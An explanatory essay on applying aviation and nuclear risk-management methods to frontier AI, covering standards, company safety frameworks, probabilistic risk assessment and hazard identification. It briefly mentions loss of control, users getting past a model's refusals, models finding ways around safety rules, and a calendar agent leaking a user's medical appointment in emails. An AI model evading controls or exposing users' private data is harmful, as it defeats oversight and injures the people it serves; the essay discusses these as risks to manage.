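# Risk management for frontier AI, modelled on aviation and nuclear power

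## What is risk management, and what would it mean for frontier AI?

Risk management means finding out what could go wrong with an activity, estimating how likely and how bad it would be, and reducing the risk to a level people are willing to accept. Airlines, nuclear plants, banks and makers of medical devices all do it, usually supervised by a regulator. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have done a version of it too, under policies they mostly wrote themselves.

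Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the large language models behind chatbots and coding agents. One such model can write software, answer medical questions and plan a holiday. The term usually also suggests danger. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) reserves it for AI that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety.

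People worry most that a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, that it could help them carry out cyberattacks, or that there could be a loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop or correct. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the nonprofit SaferAI to bring the methods of aviation and nuclear power to AI, cites expert warnings of harms ranging from cyberattacks to human extinction. It also points out that an aircraft's safety risks begin when it starts flying, whereas loss of control could happen while a company is still training the model.

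### The vocabulary of risk

A sea crossing illustrates most of the basic terms. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) uses this example to distinguish hazard from risk, which people often confuse. The ocean is a hazard, a source of possible harm, whether or not anybody sets sail. The risk depends on how you cross. It is great in a rowboat and small on the liner Queen Elizabeth, because the liner is a safeguard against the hazard.

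The same example illustrates the other terms. A scenario is a chain of events leading from the hazard to a loss: a storm blows up, waves swamp the rowboat, and the rower drowns. The drowning is the harm. Likelihood is the chance that this happens on a given crossing, and severity is how bad the harm is, such as one death in the rowboat or perhaps hundreds if a liner sinks. Risk combines likelihood and severity. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. Kaplan and Garrick thought more safeguards could make it as small as you like, but never zero.

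For an AI model, the hazard might be its ability to find flaws in software. One scenario is that a criminal group gets past the model's refusals, uses it to find a flaw in a hospital's systems, and shuts the hospital down. The harm is the effect of the shutdown on patients.

To analyse a risk, Kaplan and Garrick ask what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be if it did. Each scenario *s* therefore gets a probability *p* and a measure of damage *x*, and the risk *R* is the whole list:

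R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

People often shorten this to "risk is probability times consequence", which Kaplan and Garrick thought misleading. A 1% chance of one death and a one-in-a-million chance of 10,000 deaths both come to 0.01 expected deaths, yet hardly anyone would treat them as the same problem. Kaplan and Garrick instead use a curve that shows the chance of losing at least ten lives, at least a thousand, and so on. To draw it, they order the scenarios from mildest to worst and, for each level of damage, add up the probabilities of all the scenarios at least that bad (assuming the scenarios do not overlap). In a recent overview of the field, the risk analyst Paté-Cornell still describes risk by the probability distribution of outcomes, and cites their paper.

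Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, an American analysis of nuclear accidents from the 1970s, objected that nobody can list every accident scenario. Kaplan and Garrick accepted this point about risk analysis but not the conclusion that nobody should build reactors, since any alternative to reactors has unlisted scenarios too. They proposed adding a category called "other" and using whatever evidence there is to give it a probability, like any other entry. That evidence always includes the fact that nothing in the "other" category has happened yet. This fact gives some reassurance about a technology with decades of operating history, but much less about an AI model that is a few weeks old and can do things its predecessors could not.

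You can also put a probability on something that has never happened. Kaplan and Garrick separated frequency, which you get by counting repeated trials, from probability, which measures how confident someone is. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence you would have of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower from a well-mixed basket of 1,000, and you can have the same confidence in a one-off event.

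The drawback of this definition is that risk depends on what the person estimating it knows. Kaplan and Garrick mention a man in Los Angeles who would have said that reaching into his mailbox was perfectly safe, because he didn't know there was a rattlesnake in it. An AI company that has not tested its model for some dangerous ability is in much the same position, so a low risk estimate from that company should not reassure anyone.

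### Risk to whom?

International standards disagree about what risk is, and the disagreement matters a lot for AI. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, has a general guide, ISO 31000, for organisations of any type. In ISO's *Risk management* (2018), risk is the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect can be good or bad, so an unexpected profit counts as much as an unexpected loss. The guide covers risks that organisations face. (A third edition of ISO's *Risk management* is in draft.)

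ISO and the IEC, its sister body for electrical technology, define risk differently for people who write safety standards. Their *Safety aspects* (2014), usually known as Guide 51, defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, where harm means injury to people or damage to property or the environment. This definition covers only bad outcomes, and it doesn't depend on whose objectives they affect.

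In the hospital example, the harm under Guide 51 is the injury to patients. On a literal reading of ISO 31000, the AI company would instead consider how the attack affects its own objectives, through lawsuits, lost customers or perhaps a hostile new law. If investigators never trace the attack to the model, that effect could be close to nothing. The company could also deal with a risk to itself by buying insurance, which would leave the patients no better off. Roughly for these reasons, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) takes the general sequence of steps from ISO 31000 but prefers Guide 51 for the content. It uses "mitigation" where ISO 31000 has "treatment", to exclude options such as transferring or accepting a risk, which do not themselves reduce harm.

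ISO 31000 does allow a company to make "nobody dies because of our model" one of its objectives, and it counts anyone affected by a decision as a stakeholder. The two definitions are then nearly equivalent. But this depends on the company choosing that objective and keeping to it when a competitor is about to release something better.

Guide 51 defines tolerable risk as the level of risk that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society", and safety as freedom from risk above that level. A safe product can therefore still hurt someone. ISO/IEC are cautious about the word "safety" and recommend "protective helmet" over "safety helmet". They also tell drafters to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse alongside intended use, which is difficult for an AI system that will attempt almost anything a user types. Ziosi and colleagues found in 2026 that most organisations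 do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their AI systems.

AI companies tend not to say how they define risk. Ziosi and colleagues, in their 2025 comparison, identified OpenAI as an exception because it refers to "marginal risk", the risk a model poses compared with a baseline. How large that risk appears depends heavily on the baseline chosen. If the baseline is whatever rival models already allow, every company's marginal risk can look small while the total keeps growing.

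### The steps most industries share

Raz and Hillson (2005), in *A Comparative Review of Risk Management Standards*, compared nine major standards. Campos and colleagues take from that review five steps that most industries have in common. For a shipping line they would go something like this:

1. **Planning.** The line decides which ships and routes to cover, how much risk it will accept, who is responsible, and what money and staff they get.
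2. **Identification.** Its staff list the hazards, such as storms, icebergs and engine fires, and work out how each could lead to a loss.
3. **Analysis.** They estimate the likelihood and consequences of each scenario and decide which deserve attention first.
4. **Treatment.** The line chooses what to do, perhaps adding lifeboats or taking a more southerly route in winter, and does it.
5. **Control and monitoring.** Staff keep checking whether the risks have changed and whether the measures are working.

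In practice the steps loop. A report of ice further south than usual sends everyone back to step two.

Several later documents build on this core. In 2017 COSO, an American body that grew out of the accounting profession, published a framework for enterprise risk management, which means handling a company's risks together instead of department by department. Campos and colleagues draw on it for the organisational side: a designated senior manager for each risk, a senior committee for risk decisions, and a quick way to report changes in the level of risk to senior management.

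ISO/IEC 23894 applies ISO 31000 to AI. Organisations that follow it decide in advance how they will measure likelihood and consequences, and how they will treat risks that combine or follow one another. They also collect public information about comparable systems on the market. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation runs its AI processes overall. Risk management is only one component, and the standard is less specific about it.

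The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides risk management into four functions. "Map" covers a system's context and the risks that arise there, "measure" is analysing those risks, and "manage" is acting on them. "Govern" covers the policies and responsibilities behind the other three. It applies to every stage of an organisation's risk management, while the others can apply to a particular system at a particular stage of its life. The functions are not a checklist and do not have to be carried out in order. NIST is now revising the framework.

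The AI standards were mostly written for narrower systems than frontier models. Ziosi and colleagues note that both ISO/IEC documents largely predate general-purpose AI. Under such a standard, a developer might start by stating the system's intended use, which is easy for software that reads chest X-rays and very hard for a frontier model. Standards also change slowly. ISO reviews its standards every five years, which is a very long time in AI.

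### How AI companies came to write their own frameworks

AI companies have published their own plans for managing severe risks from their models, without waiting for standards bodies. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. These documents, called frontier safety frameworks, are built around if-then rules. If tests show that a model has reached a certain level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, the company must have certain safeguards in place.

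The idea spread through diplomacy. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, thirteen more developers voluntarily agreed to publish their own frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. They included Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai. Governments have continued to ask for voluntary commitments. Leong (2026), in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*, reported that President Trump had gathered technology executives that September to sign a voluntary framework for self-regulation.

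Campos and colleagues found it striking that the companies' policies generally neither build on the risk management literature nor refer to it. They list three gaps: no well-defined limit on risk, no quantitative or even semi-quantitative estimates, and no systematic search for hazards. The missing limit concerns them most. Without one, risk can rise gradually with each new model while safeguards fall further behind, and the company never breaks its own rules.

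The 2025 comparison by Ziosi and colleagues found much the same in the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta. Their thresholds usually describe what a model can do, but not how likely or severe the resulting harm would be. This is weaker corroboration than it looks, since Campos co-authored both papers, but the frameworks are public, so anyone can check the claim. Anthropic instead borrowed from biosafety, loosely modelling its safety levels on the US government's levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms.

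The comparison also found company practices that the general standards lack. Some companies run a quick test for early signs of a dangerous ability and start a full investigation only if they find them. Some have channels for reporting serious incidents, which ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 do not explicitly address. Others bring in outsiders to attack their safeguards.

Ziosi and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of problem in AI risk management: those where the science is unsettled, those where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and neglect, where everyone agrees what to do but companies aren't doing it. A company could name a manager responsible for cyberattack risk today, but even if it knew the literature well, it could not yet produce a trustworthy figure for the yearly probability of a catastrophic cyberattack.

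### The framework of Campos and colleagues

Campos and colleagues try to join the two traditions by keeping the companies' if-then rules and tying them to an explicit limit on risk. The table matches the four parts of their proposal to the five common steps and to NIST's functions.

| Part of the framework | What the developer does | Common step | NIST function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Reviews known risks, has experts probe the model for unknown ones, and works out how each could lead to harm | Identification | Map |
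| Risk analysis and evaluation | Sets a limit on risk and turns it into measurable thresholds | Analysis, plus the setting of acceptable risk from planning | Measure |
| Risk treatment | Puts safeguards in place and keeps checking them against the thresholds | Treatment; control and monitoring | Manage |
| Risk governance | Decides who makes risk decisions, who challenges them and who checks | The rest of planning, mainly roles and governance structure | Govern |

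The second part of the framework departs furthest from what companies were doing. A developer first sets a risk tolerance, a level of risk it must not exceed, stated as likelihood and severity over a period. It then picks key risk indicators, which are measurable signs of how high a risk is, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skill. Key control indicators measure how well safeguards work, for instance by tracking how often users get around a model's refusals. Once a model crosses a risk threshold, its safeguards must meet the matching control threshold. If they cannot, development stops until they can.

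Campos and colleagues changed the common steps in three ways. They moved setting limits from planning to analysis, because the right unit can depend on the risk, such as money for cyberattacks or deaths for biological weapons. They made control and monitoring part of treatment, reasoning that keeping risk at an acceptable level takes both safeguards and monitoring. They also followed NIST in making governance a separate part, arguing that it needs separate attention in an industry with little regulation and little experience of managing risk.

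Their scheme depends on estimating how much a given test score raises the risk and how much a given safeguard lowers it. Campos and colleagues admit that nobody can yet do this rigorously. Nobody understands in detail how AI would cause harm in the real world, and existing methods cannot prove that meeting a control threshold keeps risk under the limit. They argue that developers should still set an explicit limit, because a developer who releases a model has already accepted some level of risk through its choice of safeguards, and most outsiders currently cannot tell what that level is.

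## How do aviation and nuclear power control catastrophic risk?

Nuclear power and aviation have to reason about accidents that haven't happened yet, because they cannot manage their worst accidents by trial and error. They use deterministic safety analysis to show that a design withstands a fixed set of severe accidents, whatever their probability. They use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to estimate how often accidents will happen by combining the probabilities of the events that lead to them. Nuclear engineers argued for decades about whether PRA could work at all, and ended up using both methods.

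### Surviving a fixed list of accidents

In the late 1940s, the main protection against a reactor accident was distance. A committee under the physicist Edward Teller proposed an empty zone around each reactor, with a radius in miles equal to one hundredth of the square root of the reactor's power in kilowatts. This soon became unworkable, according to *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), an official history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A 250-megawatt reactor needed a five-mile radius, which was too much even for the vast Hanford weapons site in Washington State.

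Reactor designers drew up lists of design basis accidents and had to show that the reactor could withstand them. These are severe but credible events, such as the rupture of a main coolant pipe, the ejection of a control rod or the loss of power from the grid. The lists excluded events that were possible but not credible, such as a meteor strike.

Suppose a pipe breaks and a reactor starts to lose its cooling water. To check the design against this accident, an analyst assumes the worst starting conditions and the worst single failure of a safety system, such as a pump that doesn't start. The analyst then works out, from physics or tests, how hot the fuel would get. The design passes if the fuel stays below a fixed temperature limit. This method doesn't require an estimate of how often pipes break. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues,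 2025) explains that the pessimistic assumptions provide a safety margin, since a plant that survives the worst version of an accident should cope with milder ones.

The weakness of testing a nuclear plant against a list of credible accidents is that somebody has to judge which accidents are credible. A plant could pass every test and still have an accident caused by a series of small failures that nobody thought to include.

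Nuclear plants rely on defence in depth, which means several independent layers of protection, so that one failure does not lead to harm. A reactor has emergency cooling in case the normal cooling fails, a containment building in case the emergency cooling fails, and evacuation plans in case the building leaks. This protection depends on the layers being independent. In a common-cause failure, one cause disables several layers at once. Bartel's example is two pumps that both fail because the same people maintained them badly.

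### The search for a number

Early attempts to estimate the probability of a meltdown went poorly. In 1953 a statistician at General Electric, which ran the Hanford nuclear site, proposed treating a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions, estimating the probability of each and combining the results. Within eight months the company realised that it couldn't get realistic figures. Its staff had trouble imagining all the ways a reactor could fail, and Bartel adds that the statisticians knew too little about reactors and the engineers too little about statistics.

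In 1957, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, published a study of the consequences of a major accident. The consequences were alarming, but the study had no credible estimate of how likely such an accident was. Some of the experts it consulted refused to give a probability, because giving one would suggest that such a number existed.

A 1965 update found that a major accident would have even worse consequences because reactors had grown. The AEC hired a contractor to estimate the likelihood of such an accident, and the contractor put it between one in 100 million and one in 10 million billion per year. The lower figure implies that a reactor would run for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. The AEC attributed the error to common-cause accidents, which the contractor could not estimate properly, and shelved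 the update.

In 1970 Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked to see it. The AEC refused but promised a new study, and recruited Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at MIT, to lead it. A team of more than 50 people worked for three years on the Reactor Safety Study of October 1975, usually known by its document number, WASH-1400. It was the first full PRA of a nuclear plant, and it combined two kinds of diagram.

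### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree traces a failure back to its possible causes. Suppose an emergency pump delivers no water. The analyst finds three possible causes: a broken motor (0.5%), a stuck valve (0.4%) and a dead power supply (0.1%). Any one of them is enough, so an "or" gate joins them, and because the probabilities are small, the chance of failure is roughly their sum, 1%. Where two things have to go wrong together, an "and" gate joins them, and the analyst multiplies their probabilities, provided the two are independent.

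An event tree runs forwards from an initiating event, such as a broken pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system works or fails. Fault trees supply the probabilities for the branches.

Suppose a reactor pipe breaks once in a thousand years on average. Either of two emergency pumps can cool the reactor alone, and each fails 1% of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. Multiplying this by the frequency of the pipe break, 0.001 a year, gives an accident frequency of 0.0000001 a year, or once in 10 million years.

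Now suppose that both pumps draw on the same power supply. A tenth of each pump's failures, the 0.1% from the fault tree, then strike both pumps together. The chance that both fail becomes:

0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) ≈ 0.00108

The first term is the chance of a shared failure, and the second is the chance that both pumps fail independently. The accident frequency is now about 1.08 in a million per year, almost eleven times higher, although each pump is as reliable as before.

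| After the pipe breaks | Times per million years, independent pumps | Times per million years, shared power supply |
|---|---|---|
| First pump works | 990 | 990 |
| First pump fails, second works | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| Both fail, and the core overheats | 0.1 | 1.08 |

Adding a third pump on the same power supply would lower the frequency only from 1.08 to about 1.00 per million years. An analyst who wrongly assumed that the pumps fail independently would estimate 0.001, a thousand times too low. Giving the second pump a separate power supply would lower the frequency far more.

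A modern nuclear PRA contains thousands of such sequences and has three levels. Level 1 estimates how often the core would be damaged, as in the example. Level 2 estimates the chance that the containment then fails and releases radioactive material. Level 3 estimates the harm to public health and the environment. A regulator can compare the results with a safety goal.

The method is useful because it estimates the probability of an accident nobody has seen from events that people see often. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, illustrate this with an accident that needs three independent events, each with a probability of 1%. In 10,000 trials, the first event would occur about a hundred times, giving engineers plenty of data, while the chance of seeing even one accident would be only about 1%. Common causes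 also undermine this advantage, because a shared failure can lead to a disaster without any earlier warning signs.

### The critics of WASH-1400

WASH-1400 found that accidents were more frequent than people had expected, but that most would do less harm. It also found that small coolant leaks contributed more to risk than the large pipe break that deterministic analysis had focused on.

The publicity for the study was less careful. The AEC's chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, had already told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind at poker twice. Poker odds can be calculated exactly, but the reactor estimates were extremely uncertain. After complaints in Congress that the study made its estimates seem more certain than they were, the NRC, which had taken over regulation from the AEC, asked seven experts under the physicist Hal Lewis to review it.

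Lewis and colleagues spent a year reviewing the study. They thought the method was sound and wanted the NRC to use it more, but they were much more critical of the numbers. They could not tell whether the estimated probability of a core melt was too high or too low. They were "certain that the error bands are understated", but couldn't say by how much. They blamed thin data, poor statistics and an inadequate treatment of common causes. They also argued that no set of trees can ever be complete, so an analyst can only try to show that whatever is missing is small. They found that the executive summary, the only part most people read, described the study poorly.

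A fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama in March 1975 burned for seven hours and affected more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety. Builders had broken the rules on keeping cables apart, so systems that were supposed to be independent failed together. WASH-1400, a US government study of reactor accident risk, had not identified fire as an important cause of accidents.

An appendix to the study tried to calculate how close the plant had come to a meltdown. The last four pressure relief valves had stopped working after five and a half hours, so the analysts treated the time of failure as random, with an average of five and a half hours, and got a 63% chance that the valves could have failed sooner. But the valves had stopped because the shared tank that supplied their compressed air had run out. Lewis and colleagues considered the calculation simply wrong, since it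 put a probability on something that had a definite cause. The fire also showed a bias in the other direction, because plant staff saved the reactor by improvising, and WASH-1400 made very little allowance for people's ability to do that.

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. A senior official later recalled a "chilling effect on the staff", according to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), which also says, as a joke, that probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) was then dead for two months.

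### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. An unauthorised maintenance procedure had disabled the backup pumps. A relief valve opened as designed to reduce pressure but then stuck open, while the control panel indicated that it had closed. Coolant escaped, the operators misread the situation and turned off pumps they needed, and part of the core melted. The containment held, and the public received no significant dose of radiation.

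The Three Mile Island accident was a small coolant leak made worse by human error, the kind of accident WASH-1400 had singled out. Six months earlier, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's research and regulation did not reflect that finding. Commissions of inquiry called for more risk assessment, and probabilistic risk assessment gradually came back into use.

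WASH-1400 was only partly vindicated. It had analysed a different make of reactor and included no sequence in which operators switch off the pumps after misreading an instrument. Bartel quotes Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis group, as saying 40 years later that the study had missed no important accident sequences. That seems generous, because the study covered only reactors at full power and, in the Lewis group's view, had not justified treating fires and earthquakes as negligible.

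One member of the group, Frank von Hippel, had a deeper doubt about whether the method could ever give high confidence that the true probability of a core melt was well below the limit set by experience. The record since then gives his doubt some support. WASH-1400 put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The world's power reactors have now run for a combined total of roughly 20,000 years, and at least five have melted down: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. This isn't a clean test, because the study looked at only two American reactors and Chernobyl's design was very different. But the three Fukushima reactors melted down because one tsunami knocked out emergency power that had survived the earthquake, and an analyst who treated the meltdowns as independent events would have judged all three happening together practically impossible.

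Since 1995, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's policy has been to use probabilistic risk assessment as widely as the data and methods allow. The assessment complements defence in depth and deterministic analysis, in which plants must still be shown to withstand a fixed list of accidents.

### How rare must a failure be in aviation?

In aircraft design, the worse the effect of a failure, the rarer it has to be. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular from the Federal Aviation Administration, gives the current American version of this principle and explains how to comply with regulation 25.1309 on the systems of large aircraft.

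| Severity | Typical effect | How often it may happen | Probability per flight hour, at most about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort | Once or more in the life of each aircraft | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | Several times across a number of aircraft of the type | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | A few times across all aircraft of the type | 1 in 10 million |
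| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Never, in the life of all aircraft of the type | 1 in a billion |

The last figure, once in a billion hours, is an average over flights and applies separately to each catastrophic failure condition, meaning each distinct way the aircraft's systems could fail and cause a catastrophe. People often quote it as the permitted crash rate for airliners, but it does not cover pilots who fly a working aircraft into a hill, and other rules deal with some mechanical failures, such as an engine that bursts. The FAA states that its figures are not goals or expectations for the accident rate.

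The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that the aircraft's systems caused 10% of them. Systems on the new aircraft should therefore cause fewer than one severe accident per 10 million flight hours. Adding up every possible hazard to check this was impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided this limit equally among them, which gave each a limit of one per billion flight hours.

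The assumed number of failure conditions matters. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 50,000 hours, one condition at the limit would have about a 5% chance of ever occurring. A hundred such conditions would cause about five disasters.

The FAA doesn't rely on the calculated probability alone, partly because data on component failures are seldom precise enough. A probability up to three times the limit can still count as meeting it, but one within the limit isn't enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The FAA also has a deterministic rule that no single failure may be catastrophic, however improbable it is. Any set of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent counts as a single failure. Anyone who claims that two layers won't fail together therefore has to prove it, and engineers have to look for shared causes such as a fire in one part of the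 aircraft, a common power supply or the same software error.

Backups can also fail without anyone noticing, like the backup pumps at Three Mile Island. Until recently, American regulations allowed the FAA to approve an aircraft in which a hidden failure and one other failure could together cause a catastrophe. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule behind the new circular, limits the likelihood of such combinations and requires inspections for hidden failures where the safety assessment depends on those inspections.

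### Managing safety once the aircraft is flying

Design rules can do little about hazards such as a tired maintenance crew or a confusing procedure, so from the late 1990s regulators began to expect aviation companies to run a safety management system, a standing process for finding hazards in their own operations. A company scores each hazard for likelihood and severity, reduces the risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth, and continues to monitor it. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, published a manual for these systems in 2006 and made them an international standard in 2013.

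A company can only manage hazards it knows about, and people are reluctant to report their own mistakes if they expect a penalty. In December 1974, a TWA jet hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction, and all 92 people aboard died. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

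NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation since 1976. A pilot or mechanic who makes a mistake can report it to NASA, which removes the names and shares the lesson. The FAA generally waives the penalty if the mistake was unintentional and the report arrived within ten days, but the waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. It helps that NASA has no power to punish anyone. Because reporting is voluntary, analysts can learn from the reports that a problem exists but not how common it is.

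Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, and a colleague estimated that an airline passenger's risk of dying fell by about 97%, from one in 350,000 per boarding in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22.

It is hard to say how much of the safety gains in aviation and nuclear power came from formal risk methods. Touzet and colleagues, who advocate risk modelling, call it only "part of the explanation". Over the same decades, airlines also got more reliable engines, realistic flight simulators and devices that warn pilots when they are approaching the ground, and there was no control group to separate the effects.

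The Concorde arithmetic suggests that the billion-hour limit alone can't account for most of the improvement in safety. If system failures caused about a tenth of severe accidents, eliminating them would have removed about a tenth of the risk. The limit has also stayed the same since Concorde, so the improvement didn't come from tightening it, although aircraft that met it did replace older ones that didn't. Safety management and confidential reporting address the other causes, such as crew errors, and may well have contributed more, but I know of no study that isolates their effect.

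### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019. All 346 people aboard died. The aircraft had been through a formal safety assessment of the kind described above.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some situations. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when the aircraft seemed to be climbing too steeply. The software relied on one of the two sensors that measure the angle of the wing to the oncoming air. In both crashes that sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

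Boeing's classification of the failure allowed MCAS to rely on one sensor, because the rule against single failures applies only to catastrophic ones. Boeing had classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, on the assumption that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. Flying reported that Boeing expected pilots to see it as a familiar fault, in which the motor that trims the tail keeps running when it shouldn't, and therefore left MCAS out of their training.

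The faulty sensor set off several alarms at once, and the pilots did not immediately respond as the assessment had assumed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents but does not regulate, examined this in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). It faulted both Boeing and the FAA's guidance, which allowed such assumptions without adequately considering how several alarms at once affect pilots. Aerospace America noted that Boeing had not originally tested how all the possible alarms would affect the crew.

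An outside reviewer might have caught the mistake, but Boeing employees did much of the reviewing. American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees, who act for the FAA while on the manufacturer's payroll. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, from its Democratic majority, criticised conflicts of interest in this arrangement, fragmented oversight of MCAS and a history of FAA bias in Boeing's favour. It also described a plan at Boeing to play down MCAS.

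Air101 (2019) reported that Boeing's revised MCAS would compare both sensors, stay off if their readings differed by 5.5 degrees or more, and normally act only once. The FAA's 2024 circular, which implements instructions from Congress after the crashes, has manufacturers consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all. It also warns them not to substitute pilot action for adequate design.

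### Five industries, two kinds of analysis

Aviation and nuclear power both combine deterministic and probabilistic analysis. Touzet and colleagues found the same combination in all five industries they studied, though the proportions differed greatly.

Banks rely heavily on probability. For instance, they estimate the loss that a portfolio will stay below on 95% of days. Regulators add stress tests, in which a bank has to show that it would survive a fixed scenario such as a severe recession, however unlikely. The US Navy's submarine safety programme, by contrast, certifies a submarine only on evidence that someone can verify, such as measurements and test results. It excludes probabilistic estimates because nobody can verify them. Engineers still use probabilities for hazards that lack a track record, such as fires in lithium-ion batteries.

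Cybersecurity fits the pattern less well. Its deterministic element is mainly a method for scoring the severity of software flaws, which falls far short of showing that a system will withstand an attack. The survey is also a literature review of five selected industries, so it can't establish that every safe industry works like this. Still, the pattern is clear in aviation and nuclear power, and it makes sense because fixed tests don't depend on doubtful probabilities, and probabilistic assessments can reveal accidents that the fixed tests don't cover.

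Deterministic analysis in nuclear power shows that a plant would survive a specified list of accidents. It does not prove that the probability of a severe accident is zero, and Fukushima was hit by a tsunami larger than its designers had allowed for. Touzet and colleagues would require more of AI developers. They argue that some harms from AI are so severe that their probability must be zero, and that developers should have to prove this deterministically.

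### What the methods rely on

Both kinds of analysis need a nearly complete list of possible failures. Reactor engineers struggled to produce one, but a reactor does one job and can lose its cooling in a limited number of ways. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) argues that failures in the nuclear and aerospace industries can be specified and bounded, while those of frontier AI cannot, because the models are general-purpose and operate in open-ended environments. Unlike a coolant pipe, an AI model can also find ways around a safety rule.

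Engineers estimate the probabilities in a PRA from records of past failures. Pumps and valves fail often enough to count, and a valve in one plant is much like a valve in another. When the NRC repeated the WASH-1400 exercise in 1990, it had 15 more years of data, and its results indicated that plants were safer than the original study had found. A new AI model has no comparable failure record. A later section discusses how far PRA can work for AI despite this.

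Engineers also need to understand the design well enough to know which parts depend on which. At Browns Ferry, the hidden connections were cables and a tank of compressed air, which an inspector could in principle have traced on a drawing. Developers have no comparable drawing of an AI model, because its inner workings are learned in training rather than specified by hand. This makes it very hard to show that two safeguards are independent if both rely on the same model or on models with similar training.

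Finally, someone with no stake in the result has to check the work. The AEC both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress abolished it in 1974 because of that dual role. The NRC traces the troubles of WASH-1400 to the AEC's role as a promoter, since its officials wanted to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely. The FAA had no such dual role when it approved the 737 MAX, but it had delegated much of the checking to Boeing.

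## How can a developer find hazards before they cause harm?

A developer needs to check its model against known risks and search for risks that nobody has described yet. A small example shows why the search is difficult. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent (a language model that can act through software tools) whose only job is to resolve clashes in a user's calendar. It can list and change events and send emails.

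The user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at noon tomorrow, but already has a meeting then with a colleague, Bob. The agent suggests moving the meeting to 3 p.m., and the user agrees. The agent then emails colleagues about the change and mentions the appointment. No attacker is involved, and the calendar and the email program both work normally.

### Checking the known risks

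In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) built a public database at MIT from existing lists of AI risks. By March 2026 it held 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. They sort the risks by cause (whether a person or an AI system caused the risk, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment) and by type of harm, in seven domains with 24 subdomains. The calendar leak belongs in the subdomain on compromised privacy.

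Pooling the frameworks helps because each one has gaps. The average framework covered 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the fullest covered 20. Just 7% included risks from several AI systems interacting. About 62% of the listed risks arise after deployment and only 13% before it, which is a worrying imbalance if loss of control could happen during training. Slattery and colleagues suggest using the subdomains as a checklist in design reviews.

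The database doesn't record how likely or severe each risk is, or how risks affect one another. A risk that appears in most frameworks has had a lot of attention, but it could still be minor. Slattery and colleagues also haven't tested whether two people working separately would put a new risk in the same category.

Campos and colleagues would let a developer leave a known risk out of its assessment only if scientists agree that the risk is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model. The developer would have to document the reason, which outsiders could then challenge. Scientists disagree about loss of control, for example, so a developer would have to assess it even if its own staff found the idea far-fetched. It isn't obvious who would decide whether scientists agree.

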